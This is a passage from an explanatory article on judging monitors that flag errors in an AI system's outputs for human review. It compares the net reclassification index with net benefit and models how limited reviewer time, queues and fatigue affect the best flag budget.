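With two categories, outputs that both methods flag cancel out, so the event part is the change in the catch rate and the non-event part is the fall in the share of correct outputs flagged. Kerr and colleagues would prefer that researchers keep the older names for these quantities.

Suppose the monitor and the old method flag the same number of outputs out of *n*, and the monitor catches *d* more errors. It must then raise *d* fewer false flags. With a base error rate of *b*,

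$$\text{NRI} = \frac{d}{nb} + \frac{d}{n(1-b)} = \frac{d}{n\,b(1-b)}$$

The gain in net benefit, counted in caught errors across all *n* outputs, is

$$d + d\,\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{d}{1-p}$$

Both depend on the monitor's performance only through *d*. The table applies the formulas to the three ways of choosing 50 outputs, at a threshold probability of 10%.

| The monitor compared with | Errors the old method catches | Extra errors caught | NRI | Gain in net benefit per 1,000 |
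|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 2.5 | 19.5 | 0.411 | 21.7 |
| The 50 longest outputs | 8 | 14 | 0.295 | 15.6 |
| The AI's own confidence | 15 | 7 | 0.147 | 7.8 |

At equal flag rates, then, NRI always shows which of two monitors is better for a given AI system. But it gives no information beyond the number of extra errors caught, and it makes comparisons between AI systems harder. Catching seven more errors in 1,000 outputs gives an NRI of 0.71 if the AI makes ten errors, 0.147 if it makes 50 and 0.044 if it makes 200, although the gain in net benefit is 7.8 in each case.

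One day's results would be weak evidence for either number. The case for the monitor rests on the 15 errors that only one of the methods flagged, which split 11 to 4. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin come out at least that lopsided about 12% of the time. If the same split held for ten days, it would be very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

### When the number of flags changes

NRI and net benefit can disagree when the methods being compared flag different numbers of outputs. Suppose the team raises the monitor's budget from 100 flags to 200, and the monitor catches eight more of the 50 errors but wrongly flags 92 more of the 950 correct outputs. The event part of NRI is 8/50, or +0.160, and the non-event part is −92/950, or −0.097, so NRI is +0.063. But at a threshold of 10%, net benefit falls from 24.4 to 22.2.

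The cause is a weighting inside NRI. Let Δ*TP* be the extra errors caught and Δ*FP* the extra false flags. NRI divides the first by the number of wrong outputs and the second by the number of right ones, which is the same as

$$\text{NRI} = \frac{1}{nb}\left(\Delta TP - \Delta FP \times \frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the change in net benefit, with the base error rate *b* in place of the threshold *p*. At a base error rate of 5%, NRI gives a false flag one-nineteenth the weight of a caught error. The organisation's threshold of 10% implies a weight of one-ninth, so NRI gives false flags less than half the weight that the organisation does.

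If missed errors are very harmful, NRI is wrong in the opposite direction. At a threshold of 2%, going from 200 flags to 400 raises net benefit by about 2.0, but NRI is −0.084. NRI's weight on false flags also changes with the AI's error rate. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, a false flag has 1/99 the weight of a caught error, though it still takes the reviewer ten minutes.

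For the same reason, NRI can't show whether a result from a test set will hold in practice. Suppose a developer takes the two score cut-offs that flag 100 and 200 outputs in daily use and tests them on 1,000 outputs, half of them wrong. If the catch rate and the share of right outputs flagged change as before, NRI is again +0.063, but the looser cut-off now catches 80 more errors and adds about 48 false flags, which almost anyone would accept. In daily use it catches eight more errors and adds 92 false flags. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* (2014) found that NRI and net benefit could also diverge when the same predictor was added to models for populations at different average risk. The gain in net benefit was largest where average risk was close to the cut-off. With a strong existing model, NRI at first fell as average risk rose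 towards the cut-off, while the gain in net benefit grew.

Kerr and colleagues give a real example in which the two parts have opposite signs. They used records of 5,878 Americans, 209 of whom had a coronary event over a median of about six years, and added a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries to a standard risk model. At a cut-off of 10% risk, the event part was +0.191 and the non-event part was −0.027, for an NRI of +0.164. Weighted by the sizes of the two groups, the result was −0.020, meaning that adding the scan moved more people to the wrong category than to the right one.

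That weighted figure treats a needless treatment as being as bad as a missed heart attack, which is a problem of its own. In their reclassification table, the scan moves a net 40 future patients and 156 healthy people into the high-risk group. At a threshold of 10%, the 156 false alarms cancel about 17 of the 40 extra cases, so net benefit rises by roughly four per 1,000 people, before allowing for the cost and radiation of the scan. The exchange would be a bad one only if a doctor's threshold were above 20%. Kerr and colleagues don't recommend the weighted figure either, and want researchers to report the two parts separately.

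### Positive scores from useless information

If the monitor's scores drifted upwards while their order stayed the same, a cut-off of 10% would flag 200 outputs instead of 100, without the team deciding to flag more. Measured against its earlier scores, the monitor would then have an NRI of +0.063, even though it had no new information and its scores had become less accurate. Hilden and Gerds (2013), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, warned that poorly calibrated models can look better than they are when researchers judge them by NRI. Their underlying objection is that NRI isn't proper, so it can rate inaccurate probabilities above accurate ones.

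The category-free NRI is even easier to inflate. Suppose a monitor accurately scores the 100 outputs it flags at 32% and the other 900 at 2%. A developer then changes the 32% to 50% and the 2% to 1%, which makes the scores inaccurate and leaves the queue the same. The category-free NRI for this change is 1.14, because 32 of the 50 wrong outputs moved up and 18 down, while 882 of the 950 right outputs moved down and 68 up. In a blog post called *Net Reclassification Index*, the statistician Thomas Lumley gives a similar example and calls it silly, since nobody would make such a change on purpose. He then shows that ordinary model fitting can have a similar effect.

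Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in a paper also called *Net Reclassification Index*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 10,000 people followed for heart disease. Each person had a baseline risk score, one marker that helped to predict disease and four that were noise. The researchers fitted models to 419 people chosen at random and tested them on the other 9,581. Adding the four noise markers made predictions worse, and the AUROC fell by 0.012. Yet the category-free NRI was +0.129 and the two-category NRI, with a cut-off at 1% risk, was +0.023, both highly significant. When the researchers repeated the exercise 100 times, the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62% of the tests and the two-category NRI in 82%. The change in AUROC was never significantly positive.

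This result surprised statisticians because testing on fresh data normally removes such a bias. A model fitted to a small sample picks up chance patterns in that sample, which should make its predictions worse on new cases. In *Net risk reclassification p values*, Janes, Li and Pepe (2014) also measured how often significance tests on NRI led to false conclusions. The rate was 63% on the data used to build the models and between 19% and 34% on separate test data. A standard likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the new marker improves the model's fit, was wrong about 5% of the time, as expected. They called for an end to NRI *p*-values in scientific reports.

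Lumley explains how noise produces a positive category-free NRI. Suppose a developer adds a worthless signal, such as the last digit of each output's file number, to a monitor built with logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up weighted signals in log-odds and converts the total into a probability. With little training data, the digit gets some weight by chance, so it raises some scores and lowers others. These changes are symmetrical in log-odds but not in probability. A change of one unit in log-odds moves a score of 5% up to 12.5% or down to 1.9%.

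By themselves, those lopsided pushes would raise the average score. But the fitting procedure keeps the average predicted chance of error equal to the observed error rate, and this holds roughly within both the low-scored and high-scored groups. It therefore lowers most of the low scores a little to offset the few large rises. Three outputs that each started at 5% might end at 1.4%, 3.8% and 9.7%. Their average is still 5%, but two of the three have gone down. For outputs that started at 95%, the pattern reverses, and two of every three go up.

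Wrong outputs tend to have higher scores than right ones, because the old signals work. So wrong outputs rise more often than right ones, and NRI counts the difference as improvement. If half the outputs started at 5% and half at 95%, pushes of this size would produce a category-free NRI of 0.60 from file numbers alone. Chance errors in fitting are usually smaller in practice, and so is the effect. The effect can also occur when no score exceeds 50%, as long as the downward tilt is weaker for higher scores. When Lumley tried the same thing with linear regression, which has no such conversion step, NRI averaged close to zero. Even that was too high, because the noise had made the predictions slightly worse.

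The category-free NRI is also a poor measure of how much a genuine signal adds. Kerr and colleagues describe adding a new marker to four existing models with AUROCs from 0.5 to 0.99. The marker greatly improves the weakest model and barely changes the strongest, but the category-free NRI is 0.622 in all four cases. A buyer who wants to know what a monitor adds to the AI's own confidence scores needs a measure that depends on how good those scores already are. In the heart data, the scan changed the predicted risk of more than half the people without coronary events by less than one percentage point, and the category-free NRI gave those changes the same weight as large ones.

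### The case for NRI

Pencina and others who developed NRI replied that the critics were testing it on models that nobody should compare. Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) titled their reply to Hilden and Gerds *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025), the reply pointed out that standard fitting methods automatically make the average prediction match the average outcome. Leening and colleagues therefore thought that Hilden and Gerds's example didn't apply. They also advised recalibrating both models to a new population before assessing what one marker adds.

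Recalibration fixes the monitor whose scores have drifted. Once the developer corrects the inflated scores, the monitor flags the same 100 outputs as before and its NRI is zero. This is a reasonable step for a buyer who would recalibrate the monitor anyway. But correct averages don't prevent the problem Lumley describes, which occurs in models whose averages are right and depends on the fitting procedure keeping them right. A score that was accurate for every combination of the old score and the file number would equal the old score, because the file number carries no information, but a developer with a small training set can't achieve that accuracy. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, note that AUROC-based measures, net benefit and the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) can't show a large gain merely because a model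 is miscalibrated.

Another defence is to choose the cut-off with care. Pencina and colleagues recommend using the event rate when no cut-off is obvious. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) lists as advantages that this version is a proper measure and is directly related to net benefit. This follows from the formula above: when *p* equals *b*, the weight inside NRI is correct, and NRI is the change in net benefit divided by the base error rate. But the event rate may be the wrong threshold for acting. In Cook's example, the women studied had an average ten-year risk of heart disease of about 3%. A cut-off at that level would label 28% of them high-risk, while guidelines recommend considering statins from 7.5%. In the running example, a cut-off of 5% produces 200 flags a day, however much harm a missed error does.

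The third answer was to let users set the weights. In the weighted NRI, which Pencina and colleagues introduced along with the category-free version, *s*₁ is the saving from moving a wrong output up and *s*₂ the saving from moving a right output down:

$$\text{wNRI} = s_1\,[P(\text{wrong, up}) - P(\text{wrong, down})] + s_2\,[P(\text{right, down}) - P(\text{right, up})]$$

In the running example, *s*₁ is the 90 minutes gained by checking a wrong output and *s*₂ is the ten minutes saved by leaving a right one alone. Going from 100 flags to 200 then gains 8 × 90 minutes and loses 92 × 10, a net loss of 200 minutes a day. Dividing by 90 gives the same fall of 2.2 in net benefit. Kerr and colleagues prove that the match is exact, so weighting corrects the NRI by making it equivalent to net benefit.

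By then the two sides held similar views. Pencina, who helped to invent NRI, and Vickers, who helped to invent decision curves, both co-wrote *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models* (Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues, 2013). It concludes that measures based on decision analysis are suitable for judging usefulness because they reflect the consequences of misclassification. *Net reclassification improvement* (Leening, Vedder and colleagues, 2014), a guide for clinicians that Pencina also co-wrote, tells researchers to use meaningful cut-offs, report both parts of NRI, deal with calibration and follow any promising NRI with a decision analysis. The two sides still disagree about whether NRI is a useful first step or should be skipped.

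### What a buyer can learn from an NRI

A single NRI figure tells a buyer almost nothing, but the two parts of a two-category NRI are useful if the vendor reports them separately. With the base error rate and a threshold probability, the buyer can convert them into the change in net benefit per output:

$$\Delta\text{NB} = b \times \text{event part} + (1-b) \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{non-event part}$$

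The buyer should use the base error rate of their own AI system instead of the rate in the vendor's test set. For the move from 100 flags to 200, the formula gives 0.05 × 0.160 − 0.95 × 0.097/9, or −0.0022, which is the loss of 2.2 per 1,000.

The reclassification table contains more information than either part of the NRI. In the equal-budget example, it shows that the AI's confidence finds four errors that the monitor doesn't flag. NRI keeps only the net movement of seven errors, so it doesn't show how the two methods' flags overlap. A team could keep both methods and check the 29 outputs that only confidence flags. The yield would be 14% (4 in 29), which is above the 10% threshold, so the checks are worth making. But the monitor's next 50 flags have a yield of 20%, so a team with a little more time should check those first.

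Some teams would sort outputs into three groups, such as no check, a quick look and a full review. Kerr and colleagues advise against NRI here because it counts all moves in the same direction equally, however far they go. A wrong output that falls from full review to no check counts the same as one that falls to a quick look. In their heart data, the three-category NRI was 0.25, and the non-event part, which covers healthy people, was 0.023. Although that part was small, the new model moved a net 314 healthy people into the lowest group but also raised the number in the highest group from 248 to 404. Counting the right and wrong outputs each method puts in each group would show such changes.

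Recent statistical work on NRI focuses more on its margin of error than on its meaning. Enserro and Miller used simulations to compare ways of calculating confidence intervals. The usual formulas, which assume a bell-shaped distribution, were reliable only when the added marker had a strong effect. They recommend the percentile bootstrap, which recalculates NRI on many random resamples of the data and takes the middle 95% of the resulting values. A better interval shows how precisely a study has measured NRI, but it can't correct the weighting or the bias from useless signals.

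Medical researchers still use the measure in the way its critics objected to. *Development and validation of a nomogram integrating inflammatory-nutritional-metabolic composite indices* (2026) reports an NRI of 0.278, with a *p*-value below 0.001, for a new pneumonia score against an established one. A hospital would learn more from the paper's finding that the new score moved 19.3% of the patients whom the old score had wrongly rated high-risk down to low risk, while both scores put every patient who later did badly in the high-risk group. In *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction* (2026), which predicts complications of diabetes from genetic data, the only significant NRI was 0.078, and all of it came from patients who did not develop the complication. An error monitor with that result would save reviewers some needless checks without catching any more errors.

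## Models of limited reviewers: fixed hours, queues and fatigue

Suppose the team in the running example has time for only 50 checks a day. At a threshold probability of 10%, the best budget was 100 flags, assuming someone read every flag. If the monitor still raises 100 flags, half go unread, and its value depends on which flags the team checks.

### A fixed number of checks

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit that a model can achieve within such limits its realized net benefit. A hospital can calculate it before the model guides anyone's care. The calculation is short if reviewers pick flags at random. When *m* flags compete for *K* checks, reviewers read a share *K*/*m* of them, and caught errors and false flags shrink in the same proportion:

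$$\text{realized net benefit} = \min\left(1, \frac{K}{m}\right) \times \text{net benefit}$$

With 100 flags, the team gets half of 24.4, or 12.2. With 50 flags, it reads them all and gets 18.9. The table gives the results for all five budgets at a 10% threshold.

| Flags a day | Every flag checked | 50 checks, picked at random | 50 checks, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
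| 50 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 100 | 24.4 | 12.2 | 18.9 |
| 200 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 18.9 |
| 400 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 18.9 |

If reviewers can see the scores and check the highest first, extra flags do no harm in theory, because nobody reaches them. But reviewing in that order requires all of the day's outputs to be in before anyone starts. Many outputs can't wait that long, so reviewers take flags as they arrive, which is equivalent to picking them at random if suspicious outputs are equally common at all hours.

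A monitor that has to decide on each output as it arrives needs a fixed score cut-off. If the cut-off produces 50 flags on an average day, the daily count would typically differ from 50 by about seven, even if the AI's error rate never changed. If reviewers could check 50 flags a day, on average nearly three flags a day would go unread and nearly three checks would go unused.

In their case studies, Singh and colleagues consider a hypothetical model that selects patients for intensive care, for example when only three beds are free. This absolute limit reduces the model's realized net benefit. They then let the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers part of the loss, but it raises the penalty for each false alarm and changes the best strategy for allocating beds.

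Overtime works in much the same way for a review team. Suppose each check after the 50th costs 50% more, the equivalent of 15 minutes instead of ten. The threshold for those checks rises to 15%. The next 50 flags have a yield of 20%, so they are still worth checking, but they add only 2.8 to net benefit instead of 5.6. If overtime cost double, the threshold would be 20% and the extra checks would gain nothing.

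In an earlier study, *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated similar limits at Stanford Hospital. The model they studied predicts which patients will die within a year, so that doctors can discuss wishes for care with those patients. An average of 9.4 patients a day entered the general medicine service, and an experienced nurse's chart reviews suggested that the conversation was appropriate for about 29% of them, or fewer than three a day. The researchers limited how many correctly flagged patients doctors could see each day and allowed for patients going home before the conversation was finished. Both limits could significantly reduce net benefit. Reaching patients after they left hospital was likely to help more than adding capacity on the wards. For an error monitor, the equivalent would be a procedure for correcting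 outputs that have already gone out.

That simulation probably understates the harm from a loose cut-off. Its daily limit counted only correctly flagged patients, so false alarms cost money but didn't use up any of the doctors' capacity. In a real review queue, checking a false flag takes the same ten minutes as checking a correct one.

### When a better monitor is worth most

A team gains more from a better model when it can make fewer checks. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, used records of 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 5% of which were followed by an emergency readmission within 30 days. They simulated a clinician who sees the eight patients at highest risk each working day. Their best model, which used laboratory results, had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.728 for the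 same type of model without those results.

| Working days | Future readmissions among patients seen, better model | Weaker model | Lead of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 258 | 155 | 66% |
| Monday and Wednesday | 423 | 263 | 61% |
| Monday to Friday | 672 | 502 | 34% |

With more working days, the clinician can make up for poor predictions by seeing more patients. A clinician who saw every patient would do equally well with any model. A team that already checks most outputs therefore has less to gain from an expensive monitor than a team that checks only a few.

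The added visits also become less productive, as added flags do in the running example. With the better model, about 30% of the patients seen on the Monday schedule were later readmitted, compared with 20% of those added by Wednesdays and 10% of those added by the other three days. Mišić and colleagues assumed that a visit prevents one readmission in ten. On that assumption, adding the second day increased net savings by about $167,000 over the 847 simulated days, and the last three days together added about $55,000.

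An established risk score called LACE had almost the same AUROC as the weaker model (0.737) and almost the same net benefit. But on the simulation's Monday schedule, the clinician found only 91 future readmissions using LACE, compared with 155 using the weaker model. LACE produces a score only on the day a patient goes home, so anyone discharged on a Tuesday never appeared on the Monday list. An error monitor that scores outputs late would have the same problem, since a reviewer can't hold back an answer that a customer has already read.

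### When other requests compete with flags

Reviewers also get work that doesn't come from a monitor, such as a customer's complaint or a colleague's request for a second look. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse services where flagged and unflagged cases compete for a limited number of places and staff choose among them at random. Flagging too few cases leaves places empty, while flagging too many lets low-value cases crowd out better ones, an effect Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

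In their example, an algorithm perfectly ranks 100 people whose need for a service is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The service has 20 places. An unflagged person has a 10% chance of asking for the service, and a flagged person has a 60% chance.

- Flagging the top ten people produces 15 requests and leaves five places empty.
- Flagging the top 20 produces exactly 20 requests, and the needs of the people served add up to 14.0.
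- Flagging the top 30 produces 25 requests, so five people miss out, but the total rises to 14.2 because flagged people now take a larger share of the places.
- Flagging the top 40 brings the total back to 14.0.

Flagging more people than are needed to fill the places helps only a little here, but it helps more when there are fewer places. With only ten places, unprompted requests would fill them all and the total would be 5.0. Flagging the top 30 people raises the total to 7.1.

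Chan and colleagues prove a general rule for large systems of this kind. A manager should use the larger of two numbers of flags: the number that would just fill the available places, and the number that would maximize the average value of served requests. If every request comes from a flag, the rule reduces to filling the places with the highest-scoring cases.

In the running example, suppose colleagues send the reviewers 30 unflagged outputs a day, chosen without any idea of which are wrong. The team still has 50 checks. With 20 flags the day is exactly full and reviewers find about 13.2 errors. With 50 flags they have 80 outputs to choose from and find about 14.3, because flags take up more of their time. With 100 flags they find about 12.5. But if the reviewers simply read the flags first, 50 flags would lead them to 22 errors, so a rule about reading order can be worth much more than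 a better flag rate. (Real requests are probably better than random, since people tend to ask when something looks odd, and then the case for reading flags first is weaker.)

The rule can also conflict with the threshold probability, because Chan and colleagues count only the needs met and treat an unused place as a waste. If the team in the running example could check 400 outputs a day, the rule would fill all 400 places. At a threshold of 10%, the last 300 checks would not be worth the reviewers' time, and they should do something else instead. The rule suits staff who have no other useful work during their shift.

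Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. In it, a physician assistant can check only a limited number of patients per shift for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Commonly used cut-offs led to up to 40% fewer timely treatments than the best cut-off. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 outperformed one with 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its best cut-off. Both percentages are the largest gaps in the simulation, so a typical hospital would gain less.

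### When each check delays the next

A daily limit takes no account of when flags arrive. If an output can't go out until someone has checked it, every check also holds up the outputs waiting behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with a standard formula from queueing theory. For a single reviewer,

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+v^2}{2} \times \tau$$

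where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that checks take up, *τ* is the average time per check, and *v* is the standard deviation of check times divided by their average. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random moments and that unfinished work carries over to the next day.

The table applies it to one reviewer who can make 48 ten-minute checks a day. The last column assumes that delaying one output by an hour is as bad for the organisation as losing two minutes of reviewer time.

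| Flags a day | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait | Total waiting that one more flag adds | Threshold probability, including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 5 min | 15 min | 10.5% |
| 40 | 83% | 25 min | 2 h 55 min | 16% |
| 44 | 92% | 55 min | 11 h 55 min | 34% |

Going from 40 flags a day to 44 more than doubles the wait, although the reviewer still has time for every check. At 48 flags a day, the reviewer's full capacity, the wait grows without limit under the formula. A flag budget set exactly at capacity is therefore too high whenever outputs have to wait for their check. Every wait in the table would double if the standard deviation of check times equalled their average.

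The last column illustrates Bartolucci and Vivo's main conclusion about review, that as a queue grows, it becomes rational for reviewers to check only riskier outputs and to spend less effort on each one. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that scrutiny then falls when it matters most. Reviewers who skip flags in a busy week may be responding sensibly to the queue rather than being careless, and the remedy would be fewer flags or more reviewers.

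Skipped checks can also make the queue longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, some errors that escape review come back to the same team as rework. Suppose a task arrives every 80 minutes on average and takes a person an hour. The average wait is 90 minutes. With AI drafts, the person spends ten minutes reviewing each one, but 5% of the drafts contain an error that escapes and later takes eight hours to fix. Average work per task falls from 60 minutes to 34, but the average wait rises to about 131 minutes because a few very long jobs delay the tasks behind them. If better review in the same ten minutes halved the number of errors that escape, the average wait would fall to about 53 minutes.

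The thresholds in the table don't account for rework. When missed errors return to the same reviewers, a miss also does more harm in a busy period, so the threshold should rise by less than it does in the table.

### When the correction rate falls with load

These models assume that a reviewer who reads a flag handles it equally well on a quiet day and a busy one, except for Bartolucci and Vivo's, in which reviewers who spend less time on a check miss more errors. Robert Sorkin and David Woods questioned that assumption in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. They treated an alarm and the person who responds to it as two detectors in a row. The person can give each alarm less attention as alarms become more frequent, so the cut-off that makes the alarm most accurate by itself may work poorly for the pair. They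 concluded that designers should tune the alarm for the machine and the human together.

The running example shows how much this can matter. The correction rates in the table are illustrative assumptions. Hospital records of how clinicians respond to alerts are the closest thing to measurements of these rates. The last column counts a flag as a needless check if it doesn't lead to a correction, even if the output was wrong and the reviewer missed the error.

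| Flags a day | Errors flagged | Assumed correction rate | Errors fixed | Flags that fix nothing | Net benefit, *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 95% | 11.4 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 22 | 90% | 19.8 | 30.2 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 32 | 70% | 22.4 | 77.6 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 40 | 45% | 18.0 | 182.0 | −2.2 |

Reviewers fix the most errors at 100 flags, but net benefit is highest at 50. The second 50 flags contain ten errors, and reviewers fix seven of them. But the heavier load lowers the correction rate on the first 22 errors from 90% to 70%, which loses 4.4 fixes. The net gain is 2.6 fixes for 50 more checks, or about 5%. This is well below the 10% threshold, even though the added flags have a yield of 20%.

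The test for adding flags therefore needs a second term. If a team adds *m* flags that contain *e* errors, and the correction rate falls from *r*₀ to *r*₁ while the monitor was already flagging *E* errors, the larger budget is better only if

$$\frac{r_1 e - (r_0 - r_1)E}{m} > p$$

The second term grows with the number of errors the monitor already catches, so overloading the reviewer does more harm when the monitor is good.

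With these correction rates, 200 flags fix fewer errors than 100, so neither a lower threshold nor a higher value on missed errors can justify 200 flags. At a threshold of 5%, 200 flags was the best budget with perfect reviewers, but now 50 and 100 flags almost tie, at 18.2 and 18.3.

At the 10% threshold, 100 flags a day is better than 50 if reviewers still fix more than 77.5% of flagged errors at the higher volume. A team can measure this rate, and clearer flags or a queue that puts easily repaired errors first might keep it above 77.5%.

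### Algorithms that allow for limited reviewers

Some researchers have built such limits into the software that decides which cases people see. Most of this work concerns learning to defer, in which a system learns to send each case to an AI model or a person, whichever is more likely to be right. The person then decides the case instead of checking the AI's answer, so the results apply to error monitors only indirectly. Early methods treated people as having unlimited time and constant skill, so if one expert was better than everyone else at everything, the best policy was to send that expert every case.

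Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, gave each reviewer a hard workload limit. In their system, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the chance that the AI would decide a case correctly, and a second model estimates the same chance for each reviewer. A solver then assigns a batch of cases together, such as a day's work, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. Weights in the training data make costly mistakes count for more. Only the solver uses the workload limits, so a manager can change them when someone is on holiday without retraining the models.

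The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts about bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. They had no records of real analysts, so they created nine artificial ones whose chance of error depended on the features of each application. The six scenarios combined two alert rates with three weights for a needless rejection relative to a missed fraud. DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than the main rival method in five scenarios. In the sixth, its advantage over random assignment was too small to distinguish from chance. In that scenario and the other one that gave needless rejections the lowest weight, the models that predicted which analyst would be right did no better than guessing.

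DeCCaF sets a hard limit on how many cases each analyst can review. Its tests didn't include fatigue, so an analyst with a limit of 100 cases handles the hundredth as well as the first. Alves and colleagues also warn that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst will make that analyst's record look worse, so they suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases for a fair comparison.

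*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for human fatigue. FALCON uses the number of cases the person has already handled in the session to choose who gets the next one, because each case it sends affects the quality of the person's later decisions. It learns by trial and error on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images, with a penalty whenever it sends the person too many cases or too few.

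The researchers based their assumed fatigue curve on psychological research. Accuracy rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. For one set of everyday photographs, the simulated people started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and ended as low as 40% to 50%. FALCON beat four earlier methods on all four image collections. On the photographs, its advantage was larger when the simulated people tired faster. With every method trained on the fatigue curve being tested, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different divisions of labour, beat the best rival's by 0.8 percentage points when people stayed accurate, 3.8 points under normal fatigue and 5.0 points under rapid fatigue.

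Zhang and colleagues also used one measured curve, from a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. FALCON again did better than the competing methods. But the researchers applied the curve to simulated readers of colon tissue images, and acknowledge they tested no real people.

The measured decline is much milder than the one assumed in the running example. Tiredness during a session also affects only the later checks, whereas a heavy workload might make a reviewer hurry through all of them. Suppose reviewers in the running example start with the highest scores and their correction rate falls steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 flags. They would still fix about 6.9 of the ten errors in the second 50 flags. That is 14% of those flags, which is above the 10% threshold, so the best budget would stay at 100. A team setting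 its flag budget therefore needs to know whether extra flags make reviewers worse at the first checks of the day as well as the last.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick's *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that learns from past answers how a person's accuracy changes over time, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. The system updates its estimate when it receives feedback on whether recent answers were right. The paper tests it on three types of curve, and the evidence behind each is different.

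The best evidence comes from people who labelled everyday photographs. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They selected these nine for their decline, so the figure doesn't show how much a typical annotator tires. To test the system, they measured the accuracy curves of three annotators and simulated people who followed those curves. The system improved the human–AI team's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a standard method that ignores time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers from each person, the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

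For chest X-rays, the researchers started from measurements of how radiology residents' performance changed over a working week. Residents got worse during each day, partly recovered after midday breaks and recovered less towards the end of the week. The researchers rescaled the performance curve and exaggerated its ups and downs to make differences between methods visible. The team's AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but a hospital shouldn't expect a gain that large from residents who tire at the measured rate. For hate speech, the researchers invented three curves: a steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and an improvement with practice. Gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

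Most of the benefit on the photographs came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the person's answers were right, the gains shrank by at most 0.36 points. A review team might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple schedule that sends fewer flags when its reviewers usually do worse. Feedback was more useful when a person departed from their usual pattern. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it sends, so if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when that reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

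## Controlled experiments: what flags do to the people who receive them

In the running example, the best budget drops from 100 flags a day to 50 if the correction rate falls from 90% to 70% as the number of flags doubles. Those rates were assumptions, but experiments can test whether people respond that way, because the experimenter controls how many alarms each person gets and how many are false. Most experiments so far have used simulated control panels, medical images or hospital prescriptions rather than AI outputs.

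### How yield changes the response to an alarm

People respond faster to alarms that are usually right. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave volunteers a tracking task, interrupted it with warnings, and used bonuses and penalties to encourage both accurate tracking and quick responses. When a high share of the warnings were correct, people responded quickly. When the share was middling to low, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, and when it was low, most responses were slow.

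Getty and colleagues found that the volunteers' strategies were close to optimal for the rewards on offer, so the slow responses weren't lapses of attention. If a warning is probably false, finishing the other task first can be the better choice. If reviewers respond less as yield falls, a manager therefore can't conclude that they are tired, because rested reviewers with a sensible threshold probability would do the same.

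*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and an alarm system helped with one of them. For each ten-point rise in yield, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. The two shares were equal at a yield of around 70%, and below that people checked alarms more often than they acted on them unchecked.

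This pattern is encouraging because a flag from an error monitor is a request for a check. As yield falls, people seem to check most of the alarms they would otherwise have acted on blindly, and ignore only a few more. But only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms, and a check in such experiments can be very quick. In Schuler's own experiment, people checked by switching to another screen, which showed the answer after a half-second delay.

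Schuler also sets out when a check is the best response. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *a* the gain from acting on a real alarm instead of ignoring it, and *w* the loss from acting on a false one. If a check always reveals the truth, a person should make one when

$$\frac{k}{a} < \text{yield} < 1 - \frac{k}{w}$$

A person should ignore an alarm if its chance of being correct is below the lower limit, and act on it without checking if that chance is above the upper limit. The lower limit is the threshold probability, which is 10% in the running example. The upper limit applies when reviewers can act on a flag without reading the output, for instance by sending it back for the AI to redo. If redoing a correct output wastes 40 minutes, the upper limit is 75%, and a team should send back any output more likely than that to be wrong. The monitor's top 20 flags have a yield of 60%, so reviewers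 should still check them.

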